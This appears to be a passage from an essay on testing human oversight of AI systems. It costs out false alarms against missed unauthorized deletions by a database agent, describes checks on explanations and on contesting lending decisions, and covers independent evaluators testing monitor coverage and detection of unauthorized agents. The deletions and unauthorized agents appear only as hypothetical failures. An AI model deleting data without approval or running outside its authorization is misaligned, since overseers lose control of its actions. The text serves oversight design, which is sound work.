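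The test must also limit false alarms, or an overseer could pass by stopping every task. In the database agent example, a deletion costs £5,000 and a stop costs £50. If one task in a thousand would end in a deletion, overseers who catch 90% of these save an average of £4,500 per thousand tasks. If they also stop 10% of the harmless tasks, those hundred or so stops cost about £5,000, and the company would be better off without overseers. The break-even point is a false alarm rate of about 9%. At 5%, oversight saves about £2,000 per thousand tasks, before paying the overseers. Nobody should set the limit for injuries or wrongful arrests by this calculation alone, but the same trade-off between missed harms and false alarms exists there.

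If the group without the explanation does just as well, the company can keep its overseers and drop the explanation. If both groups miss the threshold, the company should not count oversight as protection against that kind of harm.

The check on reasons does not require human readers, because testers only have to change the input and rerun the system. Many systems give different answers to the same input, so testers should run each version several times and compare how often each result occurs. Explanations that fail this check should not go to overseers or courts, even if people understand them well.

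The part about contesting a decision applies only when the system decides something about a person. Testers would give each participant a decision, its explanation and the data behind it, with one mistake that changed the outcome. If the mistake concerned A's years in the job, the lender's sentence about income would probably fail, while a notice that stated both routes would be much more likely to pass. A lawyer who did not work on the system would then judge whether the participants' complaints are grounds for a legal challenge, and whether a court could decide them from the records.

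A company shouldn't run all this on itself. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes one possible arrangement, in which independent evaluators work inside a developer and test specific claims about its safety. These claims include that monitors cover every internal use of the company's AI, and that the monitors would detect agents running without authorization. Apollo Research has announced a first pilot with OpenAI. Evaluators could test a claim such as "our overseers stop unauthorized deletions" in the same way, with access to the real records that the test needs. For a lender, a financial regulator could run the test.

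The evaluators would have to repeat the relevant parts of the test whenever the company changed the model or the explanation, which could be expensive for a system that changes every few weeks. The company could reduce this cost by limiting what the system can do. If the database blocks every deletion that a person hasn't approved, overseers no longer have to predict unauthorized deletions, and the evaluators can concentrate on whether people approve deletions they shouldn't.
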